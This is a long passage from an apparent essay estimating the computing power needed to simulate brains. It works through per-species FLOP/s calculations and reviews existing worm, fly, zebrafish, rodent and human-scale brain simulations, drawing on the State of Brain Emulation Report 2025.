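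Another difficulty is that Landauer's principle applies only to steps that destroy information. The planets lose hardly any energy as they orbit the Sun, yet predicting their positions takes a lot of arithmetic. If the brain relied on processes like that, simulating it might take more FLOP/s than the limit suggests. Such processes seem unlikely in a warm, wet brain full of friction and random noise. Carlsmith thinks the FLOP/s required are unlikely to exceed the limit, and various experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind, though not all were. He doesn't consider the method airtight, and some of the arguments he found persuasive don't rely directly on Landauer's principle.

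Ma and Guo use the same principle to support their own total, but any smaller total would also pass this test. They calculate that 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s would need at least 2.37 watts, and they estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. They conclude that the brain is 79% efficient and that their total is therefore reasonable. By the same calculation, the minimum for 10^15 FLOP/s is less than half a milliwatt. The 79% figure shows only that their total is close to the highest the test allows. It measures the brain's efficiency only if the total is already correct.

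Real neurons seem to use far more energy per bit than the thermodynamic minimum. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much. Dividing the limit of 7 × 10^21 bits per second by these factors gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second, close to the mechanistic range. However, this lower range depends on measurements of how much information synapses and cells carry, so it is no longer an independent check.

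Without that adjustment, the limit is 70,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. It still suggests that the roadmap's metabolome level, at 10^25 FLOP/s, is far more detailed than the brain's tasks could require. It doesn't rule out 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the estimate for replacing every neuron with a seven-layer network. Counting only Ma and Guo's 3 watts would lower the limit to 10^21 FLOP/s, just enough to exclude that estimate, but this requires knowing which part of the brain's energy goes to computation.

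## The formula applied to other animals

The human formula gives an estimate for any animal whose neuron count, synapse count and firing rates researchers have measured, though for most species at least one of these is still a guess. The table uses the human estimate's figures of 13 FLOP per neuron each millisecond, as in Izhikevich's model, and 10 FLOP per synaptic update. In the last column, every synapse updates each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. Both totals leave out learning and other signals.

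| Species | Neurons | Synapses | Spikes per neuron per second | FLOP/s, event-based | FLOP/s, update every millisecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 6,200 | Most neurons don't spike | 4 × 10^6, neurons only | 7 × 10^7 |
| Fruit fly | 1.4 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^7 | 1 (guess) | 2.3 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 9.6 × 10^5 | 3.4 × 10^8 (guess) | 1 (guess) | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^12 |
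| Mouse | 7 × 10^7 | 2.2 × 10^11 (guess) | 1 (guess) | 3.1 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| Human | 8.6 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^14 | 0.5 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^18 |

The counts for the worm and fly, and the neuron count for the mouse, come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The worm and fly counts are the most reliable because researchers have traced complete wiring diagrams for both animals. But a single release site in a fly often faces several receiving neurons, so the fly's synapse count depends on whether one counts release sites or pairs of cells.

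Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole mouse brain. The table's figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying a density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, from a piece of visual cortex, by a brain volume of about 440 cubic millimetres. Using the density given earlier for mouse cortex, one synapse per cubic micrometre, would double the estimate, and other brain regions may have quite different densities.

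The honeybee row is the weakest because its synapse count assumes that a bee has as many synapses per neuron as a fly. With 1,000 synapses per neuron instead, the bee's totals would be about 2 × 10^10 and 10^13 FLOP/s. The bee's neuron count, 960,000, comes from Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa's *Cognitive Architecture of a Mini-Brain* (2001). The human row uses the 2009 neuron count by Azevedo and colleagues, with the synapse count and firing rate from the worked example.

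### The fly by hand

The fly's total has three ingredients:

> Neurons: 1.4 × 10^5 × 13 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second = 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s
>
> Synapses, event-based: 5 × 10^7 × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOP = 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s
>
> Synapses, every millisecond: 5 × 10^7 × 1,000 steps per second × 10 FLOP = 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s

The neurons account for almost four fifths of the total with event-based counting, but the synapses account for more than 99% with an update every millisecond.

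Updating neurons takes more computation than processing spikes in the first case because a fly's neurons have few synapses, about 360 each on average. At one spike per second, a neuron receives 360 spikes each second, which take 3,600 FLOP to process, while updating the neuron itself takes 13,000. A human neuron in the table has about 2,300 synapses and receives about 1,200 spikes per second, which makes the two terms nearly equal. Counting only synapses, as most published human totals do, would miss most of a fly's computation.

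Whether the neurons need more computation than the synapses depends on the firing rate. They need equal amounts at 3.6 spikes per second, and at 10 the synapses would need almost three times as much as the neurons. With a more detailed neuron model, the result is less sensitive to the firing rate. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would need 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the synapses could match that only if the average neuron fired more than 300 times a second. If every neuron fired 1,000 times a second, event-based counting would give the synapses the same 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s as updating them every millisecond.

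### Counts from the State of Brain Emulation Report

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses more detailed models for some of the same animals. It follows Skocik and Long in counting the operations that each model's equations need, then multiplies by the number of neurons and synapses. All operations use 16-bit numbers.

The report considers two scenarios. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. The more complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse draws on a pool of resources that shrinks with use and then recovers, so later spikes in a rapid series can have less effect. Neither scenario includes neuromodulators, glia or lasting plasticity, so a brain simulated this way could not form new long-term memories. The report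 doesn't treat the complex scenario as an upper bound, since a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

| Species | Neurons | Synapses | Computation | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 6,200 | Within reach of a modern graphics processor | Fits on one |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Not determined | No estimate | No estimate |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | Within reach of a modern graphics processor | Fits on one |
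| Mouse | 70 million | 500 million per cubic millimetre | 10^14 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | Not determined | 10^19 FLOP/s | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |

The two figures for the mouse differ by a factor of 50 to 100. The lower one, 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, is from the report, and the higher one is from the online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues. The higher figure probably includes constant synapse updates, while the lower one includes updates only when there are spikes. If each of a mouse neuron's roughly 3,100 synapses takes 10 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds, the usual step in simulations of this kind, the synapses need about 50 times as much computation as a five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Dropping the updates between spikes would therefore account for most of the difference. On this reading, the human figure of 10^19 FLOP/s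 is also based on constant updates. It is five times the table's total for updates every millisecond, and nearly 5,000 times the event-based total.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons 2025), an introduction by one of the report's lead authors, estimates that a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations per second. For a fly, that is 1.4 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second, which includes the 5 × 10^11 calculated above for constant updates. For a human brain, it is about 10^17 to 10^18, at most a tenth of the summary's 10^19. A single estimate per neuron can't fit both species under constant updates, because a human neuron has more than six times as many synapses as a fly neuron.

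Event-driven updates also save much less in a small nervous system than in a large one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that they save several orders of magnitude for every species it covers, even in the complex scenario, where neurons still update at each step. That is hard to reconcile with the worm's neuron and synapse counts. Its 300 neurons, with five compartments each, need 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s by Izhikevich's operation count, however rarely the synapses update. For event-driven updates to save even a factor of 100, each of the 6,200 synapses would have to need 29,000 FLOP per millisecond without them, almost five times as much as an entire neuron. Savings of several orders of magnitude are far more plausible for mice and people.

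For the mouse, memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. One Blackwell Ultra graphics processor could supply 10^14 FLOP/s, but it has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1 to 2 terabytes would take four to seven of them.

### The missing zebrafish

The report gives no computing estimate for the larval zebrafish, one of the five animals it covers, because it found no reliable count of the fish's synapses. Researchers can record a larger share of the larval zebrafish's neurons at once than in any of the other four animals. Several groups have also imaged a whole larval brain in enough detail to see synapses, but tracing the neurons through those images and correcting the errors takes much longer. The online summary lists the synapse counts for both the fish and humans as still to be determined, but the report uses published estimates for humans and found no equivalent for the fish.

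The larva's synapse count is unknown, but a rough range follows from assuming that each of its 100,000 neurons has between 360 synapses, like a fly's, and 3,100, like a mouse's. At one spike per second, event-based counting gives 1.7 × 10^9 to 4.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Updating every synapse each millisecond gives 4 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The unknown synapse count changes the event-based total by less than a factor of three and the millisecond-update total by almost nine. For those who accept event-based counting, the estimate is usable without an exact synapse count, but it still requires the fish's firing rate.

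### Neurons that don't spike

The event-based formula does not work for *C. elegans* because most of its neurons send graded signals. Their voltage changes smoothly, and they release more neurotransmitter as it rises. The worm's motor neurons, for example, appear to lack the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes. A few neurons, including some motor neurons involved in defecation, do fire all-or-nothing pulses driven by calcium, but nobody has measured their typical rates across the nervous system.

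A worm's neurons produce almost no spikes, so counting computation per spike would give a figure near zero for synaptic transmission, even though the animal plainly uses its synapses. A simulation has to update them at regular intervals instead. At 10 FLOP per synapse per millisecond, the 6,200 synapses need 6.2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, about 16 times as much as the neurons. Slow signals might allow updates every 10 milliseconds, which would reduce the figure for synapses to 6 × 10^6 FLOP/s, close to the figure for neurons.

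Signals that add little to the human total also take up a larger share of the worm's, because the worm lacks the huge number of spikes through synapses that outweighs them in humans. The original wiring diagram, published in 1986, showed about 600 electrical synapses alongside 5,000 chemical ones. At 4 FLOP per millisecond each, the electrical synapses need 2.4 × 10^6 FLOP/s, more than half of what all the neurons need. The worm's genes also encode more than 300 neuropeptides. If every neuron responded to all of them ten times a second, at 2 FLOP per response, that would add 1.8 × 10^6 FLOP/s. The real number should be lower, because each neuron has receptors for only some of the peptides.

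Insects use both spikes and graded signals. A fly's photoreceptors and many of the neurons they feed use graded signals, and the visual system contains more than half of the fly's neurons. If half of the fly's synapses release neurotransmitter continuously and each need 2 FLOP per millisecond, they would take 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, more than 20 times the event-based total in the table. Even if only 2% of the synapses worked this way, they would need slightly more computation than all the neurons do. The table's figure of 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s for the fly is therefore probably too low, and so is the honeybee's.

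Firing rates are uncertain even for animals whose neurons do spike. Larval zebrafish neurons use spikes much as mammals' neurons do, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* collects measurements from several types. In the cerebellum, Purkinje cells produce simple spikes about 9 times a second and complex spikes about 0.3 times a second, while output neurons fire about 4 times a second. Some neurons involved in balance barely fire at rest, and certain motor neurons in embryos fire in bursts of 40 to 50 spikes per second. A whole-brain average depends on how many neurons of each type there are and what the fish is doing.

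The table's rate of one spike per second is a placeholder for flies, bees and mice, and better recordings may take a while. Calcium imaging, the usual way to follow many neurons at once, typically takes 1 to 30 images a second and misses individual spikes in many types of neuron. Schons describes a recording from the fly's central brain that followed about 1,500 neurons, roughly 1% of the total, at 8 to 12 images a second.

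### Scaling by neurons, mass or energy

When a species lacks most of these measurements, a common shortcut is to scale the human total by the number of neurons. This works fairly well with event-based counting. Dividing each total in the first table by the neuron count gives 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron for the worm, 17,000 for the fly, 25,000 for a person and 44,000 for the mouse. These figures differ by less than a factor of four, partly because the same neuron model contributes 13,000 FLOP/s to each.

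With updates every millisecond, scaling down from the human brain by neuron count would overestimate the worm's computation by a factor of 100 and the fly's by a factor of six. The worm has about 20 synapses per neuron and needs 220,000 FLOP/s per neuron, while a person needs 23 million.

Brain size is a worse guide, because neurons are packed much more densely in some brains than in others. A fly has about 3.5 million neurons per cubic millimetre, a mouse 160,000 and a person roughly 70,000, based on the brain volumes that Zanichelli and colleagues list. Scaling the human event-based total by volume would give 7 × 10^7 FLOP/s for the fly, about 1/35 of the figure from the direct calculation. A larval zebrafish has twice the brain volume of a fly but fewer neurons.

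Even among mammals, brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), her review, lists 1.6 billion neurons for the 76-gram brain of a capybara, the largest rodent, and 6.4 billion for the 87-gram brain of a rhesus monkey. Larger rodent brains tend to have larger neurons, spaced further apart, whereas primate brains gain neurons roughly in proportion to their mass. Scaling the monkey's count down to the capybara's brain mass would give about 3.5 times as many neurons as the capybara has.

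A brain's energy use seems to follow its number of neurons more closely than its mass does. Herculano-Houzel found in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) that average glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40% across six species of rodents and primates. For these animals, scaling by energy gives nearly the same answer as scaling by neurons, so agreement between the two methods adds little evidence. These are averages over whole brains, and within a brain, a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses at least ten times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum.

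For insects, the energy figures are much rougher. Schons puts a fruit fly's lifetime energy use at 0.014 kilocalories over 60 days, an average of about 11 microwatts. At the human brain's ratio of 2.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s to 20 watts, this corresponds to 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, half the direct estimate for the fly. The match is probably luck, because the energy figure appears to cover the whole animal, and the muscles must account for a good part of it.

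For an elephant, the formula's result depends heavily on which neurons one counts. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014) that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. About 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex.

| What the estimate scales by | Elephant relative to human | FLOP/s, from the human event-based total |
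| --- | --- | --- |
| All neurons | 3 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 0.35 | 7 × 10^14 |
| All neurons, with each cerebellar neuron counted as a tenth | 1.3 | 3 × 10^15 |

The last row uses the energy ratio from rodents and primates, which may not hold for elephants. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and typically receive input at only about four synapses, so assigning each one the average human neuron's share of computation clearly overestimates what it does. The human total has the same problem, since about 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum. A better estimate for either species would treat granule cells separately, with a simpler neuron model and their own synapse counts and firing rates.

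### What a larger figure means

A larger figure for one species means only that simulating its brain takes more arithmetic, and it may not mean that if the two species' figures were calculated by different rules. For example, the fly's total with updates every millisecond is 30 times the honeybee's event-based total, although the bee has about seven times as many neurons.

The figure also does not rank animals by ability. The formula has no term for wiring, so randomly reconnecting a mouse's neurons, with the same number of synapses and the same firing rates, would not change the estimate, though the mouse could presumably do nothing useful. A brain may also use much of its computation to control a large or complicated body. The billions of neurons in an elephant's enormous cerebellum, for example, may serve its trunk and its other unusual ways of moving and sensing, without making it better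 at solving problems in general.

Animals with larger totals often have a wider range of behaviors. A worm crawls, follows chemical and temperature gradients, and learns which smells go with food. A fly also flies, courts, fights and grooms itself. Its event-based total is about 600 times the worm's. The mouse's total is over 1,000 times the fly's, but there is no scale on which a mouse is 1,000 times as capable as a fly.

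The figures are more useful as upper limits on the computation a particular ability requires. If a given number of FLOP/s is enough to simulate everything an animal's brain does, it is enough for any one of the animal's abilities. The smallest animal with an ability provides the tightest limit. Worms, flies and mice can all follow a smell to food. The mouse's total puts the limit for this at 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, while the worm's puts it below 10^8, even with every synapse updated each millisecond. A mouse may track a smell better, or in harder conditions, and its extra computation might be part of the reason, but we can't tell from the totals how much of that computation is used for tracking smells.

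## What the brain simulations built so far show

All the totals so far are based on the assumption that a simulation with enough biological detail would do what the animal does. Each brain simulation built so far gives evidence about how much computing a level of detail takes in practice and whether a model with that detail behaves like the animal. Researchers know how the neurons of worms and flies connect, so models of those animals are more informative about behaviour. Models of mammalian brains are more informative about computing, because they are large enough to strain supercomputers.

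A model can also reproduce an animal's behaviour through different internal causes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match the animal's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten features, and no model scored highly on all of them.

### The worm

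*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate. It has only about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after a 15-year project. Four decades later, no model reproduces the worm's full range of behavior.

OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, connects a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated body. Its neuron models range from integrate-and-fire units to Hodgkin-Huxley models with many compartments. The simulated worm can do basic crawling, but it can't yet learn or follow chemical or temperature gradients. The project compares its movements with tracking data from real worms. In the version described in 2018, signals passed from the nervous system to the body but not back.

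In 2024, Zhao and colleagues closed that loop with BAAIWorm, a model of 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The neurons drive a body with 96 muscles and receive signals from its surroundings. The body and surroundings run in real time, at 30 frames per second. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, and the correlations between its neurons resemble those in calcium recordings. Removing the neurons' branches or connections impaired forward movement, so the behaviour depends on the simulated nervous system.

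However, Zhao and colleagues checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings from only five neurons. They set the connections' properties by searching for values that gave realistic activity, and many sets of values might do that. The model also reproduces only this one kind of movement.

A shortage of computing power doesn't explain these limits. Suppose that each of BAAIWorm's neurons had 1,000 compartments, and that each compartment took seven times as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, because it has 14 types of channel instead of two:

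> 136 neurons × 1,000 compartments × 7 × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 10^12 FLOP/s

That is about 1% of what a single V100 can do. If an accurate simulation of the worm needed 1,000 times as much, ten V100s would still be enough for the arithmetic.

Data are much scarcer. Researchers have electrically recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm infers many values from other species. In one of the larger sets of recordings from moving worms, Atanas and colleagues followed about 150 neurons in the head at 1.7 images per second for 16 minutes per animal. The 1986 wiring diagram combined parts of five worms, and later diagrams show that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, which may carry some of the signals that Randi and colleagues detected outside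 the wiring.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions were accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. In the type of network that improved most with more data, doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would predict only the neurons' activity and would not simulate the worm's senses or movement.

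The worm therefore gives little support to the view that brains need more computation than people think. It doesn't support low estimates either, because nobody knows which of the missing facts matter. Simple model neurons might be enough once researchers have measured how each real neuron responds to its inputs. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to do this by systematically stimulating the neurons. But a simulation of the worm might also need all of BAAIWorm's detail, or more. The worm has so few neurons that the extra computation would be small, but with the same assumptions about compartments and channels, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

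### A fly brain with simple neurons

Two early models of the fly brain suggest that accurate wiring matters more than simulating each neuron in detail. Huang and colleagues (2019) and Higuchi and colleagues (2022) each modelled about 15% of the fly's neurons before a complete connectome existed, so they used the cells' shapes to guess which ones connect. Huang's group used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and Higuchi's used Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which take over 200 times as much arithmetic by Izhikevich's count. Neither model could predict much about the activity of particular neurons.

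Philip Shiu and colleagues had the whole wiring diagram when they built their model in 2024. It contains more than 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and over 50 million synapses. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses and on a single constant, W, that is the same throughout the brain:

> strength of connection = ± number of synapses × W

The sign depends on whether the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter excites or inhibits other neurons. Shiu and colleagues fitted only W. They chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding organ fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other values came from the connectome and earlier experiments.

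Shiu and colleagues then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae. They activated taste or touch neurons in the model and compared the resulting activity in other neurons with calcium recordings from real flies. They also silenced neurons in the model and in flies to see which ones a behaviour needs, and used light to test whether activating a neuron was enough to trigger the behaviour. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. It unexpectedly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. In a companion study, researchers used the model to identify different circuits that make a fly stop walking in different situations.

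This is the best evidence so far that point neurons can be enough. At 5 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the model's neurons take about 6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and the earlier event-based count for a fly's synapses adds 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s. The total is about a hundred-thousandth of a V100's capacity.

However, if many of the tested neurons had no effect on the behaviour, a model could get a high score like 91% by usually predicting no effect. The tests of feeding were also not completely independent of the fitting, because the feeding circuit was used to set W. The most important limitation is that the model has no body, so its "behaviour" is activity in neurons that researchers already associate with a movement.

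Feeding and grooming are also behaviours that a simple model has a good chance of getting right, because a taste or a touch starts a signal that quickly travels through the wiring to a motor neuron. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect, whereas in a real fly it could release other neurons from that neuron's influence. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and learning, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation. A fly's decision to court, or its memory of a rejection, might depend on the features that the model omits or simplifies. The results therefore support using simple neurons to model feeding and grooming, but give much weaker grounds for using them to model other behaviours.

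### Learning what the wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram doesn't specify how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) filled in these values for part of the fly's visual system by training a model of it. The model has about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns, with connections taken from electron microscope images. Its neurons exchange graded signals rather than spikes. The researchers adjusted the synapse strengths, time constants and resting voltages for each type of cell until the network could detect motion in clips from an animated film.

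Although the researchers trained the network only on the task, its model neurons responded to light, dark and directions of motion as the corresponding cells had in earlier experiments. The match was much worse when they changed the wiring or the signs of the connections. The study is good evidence that wiring and a known task can make up for many missing measurements. The method is harder to use for circuits whose task is unknown.

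Matching behaviour alone constrains a model much less. Cowley and colleagues (2024) recorded 459 pairs of courting flies, after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males. They trained an artificial network to predict the males' movements and songs, switching off the unit that stood for any silenced type. The correlation between such units and recordings from real neurons was only 35%. That is impressive for a network trained without neural data, but the network could well be producing the right behaviour in a different way from the fly's brain.

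### Simulated flies with bodies

Several groups have built detailed simulations of a fly's body, but without a working fly brain. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk and groom. A 2024 version can also see and smell, and can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a body with 67 segments that walks, flies, makes rapid turns and navigates winding trenches. It is controlled by an artificial neural network trained by reinforcement learning and by imitating real flies.

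Vaxenburg's simulated fly moves realistically without a connectome, which is a good reason to be careful with videos of walking flies. When a model of the fly's brain is connected to a trained body, the training may be responsible for most of what viewers see. For example, NeuroMechFly used Lappalainen's visual model in a task where one fly follows another. The connectome helps process what the fly sees, but the whole animal is not a simulation of a fly's nervous system.

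Researchers could test any claim about a simulated fly with a body by shuffling the connectome and running the simulation again. If the fly still walks and grooms normally, the wiring isn't producing those behaviours. They could then silence particular neurons in the model and in real flies and compare the changes in movement. Shiu's group made similar comparisons using a model without a body. Independent groups should run these tests, since people who build the models may have a financial interest in them. Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu co-wrote, discloses that he holds equity in Eon Systems.

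Some behaviours can be simulated with little neural detail. Zebrafish larvae adjust their swimming when the scene around them appears to move, which keeps them in place in a current. Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduced this with a model called simZFish, in which each unit represents a large group of similar neurons and stores only their average firing rate. A physical robot with the same controller held its position in moving water. This level of detail, the coarsest in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, was enough for the task, but the result does not show that it is enough for everything a zebrafish does.

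### Detailed models of the cortex

The Blue Brain Project took the opposite approach and modelled a small part of a rat's brain in great detail. Its recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch, with 4.2 million compartmental neurons of 60 shapes and 14.2 billion synapses. The project had no connectome for this tissue, so it placed model neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until synapse density matched measurements.

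The model's spontaneous activity and the timing of its responses to simulated whisker movements resembled those of a living rat. But whisker signals go mainly to a part of the cortex that the model isn't meant to represent. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac also criticised the method because it produces connections that are statistically realistic but aren't those of any actual brain. As with Prinz's simulations of crab neurons, different settings can produce similar activity, so matching a rat's activity doesn't show that the model has the right mechanism.

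Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. They could show it films through a simulated thalamus, the structure that relays signals from the eyes. The model's firing rates and preferences for moving patterns resembled recordings from mice. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electric currents measured at different depths in the cortex. They improved the match by changing the strengths of connections and adding feedback from other areas. As in the fly, better information about connections improved the model, and more detailed neurons were not needed.

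A 2025 simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku extended detailed neuron models to the whole mouse cortex. According to *CerebroSim*, it has 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 of the machine's nodes at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, roughly 680 times Izhikevich's figure for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. If the simulation ran slower than real time, each simulated second took more than 8 × 10^8 FLOP per neuron.

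At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need at least 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 700 times the top of Carlsmith's range. The simulation is useful for measuring how much computing such detail requires, but it can't show that a brain needs the detail, because it has no body or task that would let us compare its behaviour to a mouse's.

### Simulations with billions of neurons

Researchers have also run much larger networks of simpler neurons. The table lists four, all using point neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a preprint on the simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the figures for the first two, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the figures for the other two.

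| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Computing time per simulated second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, cortex on the scale of a cat's (2009) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^12 | 147,456 processors | 643 seconds for each spike per second in the average firing rate |
| Cortical network on the K computer | 1.9 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 seconds |
| Human-scale cerebellum on the K computer | 6.8 × 10^10 | 5.4 × 10^12 | 82,944 nodes | 578 seconds |
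| Fudan, human brain scale | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 seconds |

*Digital Twin Brain* reports 0.887 trillion synapses for the IBM simulation, which is probably a misprint for 8.87 trillion. The title of IBM's paper, as listed in *CORTEX* (2024), gives 10^13 (10 trillion) synapses. The lower figure would mean about 550 synapses per neuron, whereas earlier versions of the simulator had 6,300 to 8,000.

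The two simulations on the K computer, a Japanese machine that preceded Fugaku, show that the number of neurons isn't a good guide to how long a simulation takes. The simulated cerebellum had 37 times as many neurons as the cortical network but half as many synapses, and it ran about four times as fast on the same number of nodes. Other differences between the programs also contributed to the difference in speed.

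The IBM and Fudan simulations responded differently to firing rates. IBM's running time was roughly proportional to the average rate, as event-based counting would predict. Fudan's researchers tried average rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second, and the slowdown ranged from 65 to 119 times. If the lowest rate ran fastest, more than four times as many spikes took less than twice as long to simulate. A straight line through those two points gives a slowdown of about 50 at 0.5 spikes per second. Most of the running time at that rate would then go to work that doesn't depend on spikes, so the low firing rates of real brains would save much less time on this machine than event-based counting predicts.

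### Why the machines are so large

All these machines could do far more arithmetic than the estimates require. The K computer could perform 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If neurons in its cortical network fired seven times a second, which was the average in an earlier simulation of this type, and each arriving spike took 10 FLOP, then for each simulated second:

> Arithmetic available: 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 2,482 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP
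>
> Arithmetic estimated: 1.1 × 10^13 synapses × 7 spikes × 10 FLOP ≈ 8 × 10^14 FLOP

In the time the simulation took, the machine could have done about 35,000 times the estimated arithmetic. The same calculation for the cerebellum, including its many neurons, gives a factor of about 9,000. A more demanding model of synapses would explain part of the gap. But even if every synapse in the cortical network needed 10 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds, the total would be only 4% of what the machine could have done.

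The main reason is probably that the simulations use little of the processors' capacity. The mouse simulation ran at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s on Fugaku, about 2% of the 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith lists for the whole machine. Networks of point neurons may use an even smaller share, because detailed neurons require more arithmetic on data the processors already hold.

Fetching synaptic weights from memory probably takes much of the running time. Based on the figures in the table, IBM's simulation processed about 94,000 arriving spikes per second on each processor. At 10 FLOP per spike, that is about a million FLOP/s, while processors of that period could perform billions.

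A spike often has to reach neurons on other processors before the simulation can calculate their next response, and processors that finish early must wait for the others. Adding processors increases the amount of arithmetic the simulation can do, but also means that more spikes have to travel between processors. Fudan's team placed connected neurons together to reduce this traffic, but in its model about 29% of connections in the cortex go to other regions.

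Memory limits how small the machine can be, because each synapse needs storage even when no spikes arrive. IBM's machine had 144 terabytes, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Fudan's graphics processors had 16 gigabytes each and 224 terabytes in total, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. At these rates, the 2 × 10^14 synapses in the worked example would need about 900 to 3,200 terabytes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a very similar estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes.

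Storing that many synapses would take 3,000 to 11,000 Blackwell Ultra graphics processors. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, they would supply roughly 100 to 300 times the middle total of 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Fudan's team needed less memory because its model has fewer synapses, about 1,000 per neuron in the cortex and 100 per neuron in the cerebellum and brainstem.

On the machines people have used so far, the FLOP/s estimates are a poor guide to the size of computer a simulation needs. This doesn't show that the estimates are too low, because different hardware, with memory closer to the arithmetic, might waste less of its capacity.

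Large computers are no longer rare. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists the supercomputer El Capitan at more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and puts the theoretical capacity of the 100,000 H100 graphics processors in xAI's Colossus cluster at over 10^20 low-precision FLOP/s. The middle estimate for a human brain is less than 0.3% of El Capitan's capacity, so if that estimate is even roughly right, something other than a lack of computing capacity prevents people from running a brain. *CerebroSim* describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the usual count for a human brain, on a supercomputer called LineShine.

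### Whether the large simulations do anything

The cerebellum simulation on the K computer came closest to reproducing a behaviour. Yamaura, Yamazaki and colleagues tested it on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's Purkinje cells varied their firing rate between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 measured in various animals. This is a reasonable check on one type of cell, but the range is broad, and the reflex is a small part of what the cerebellum does.

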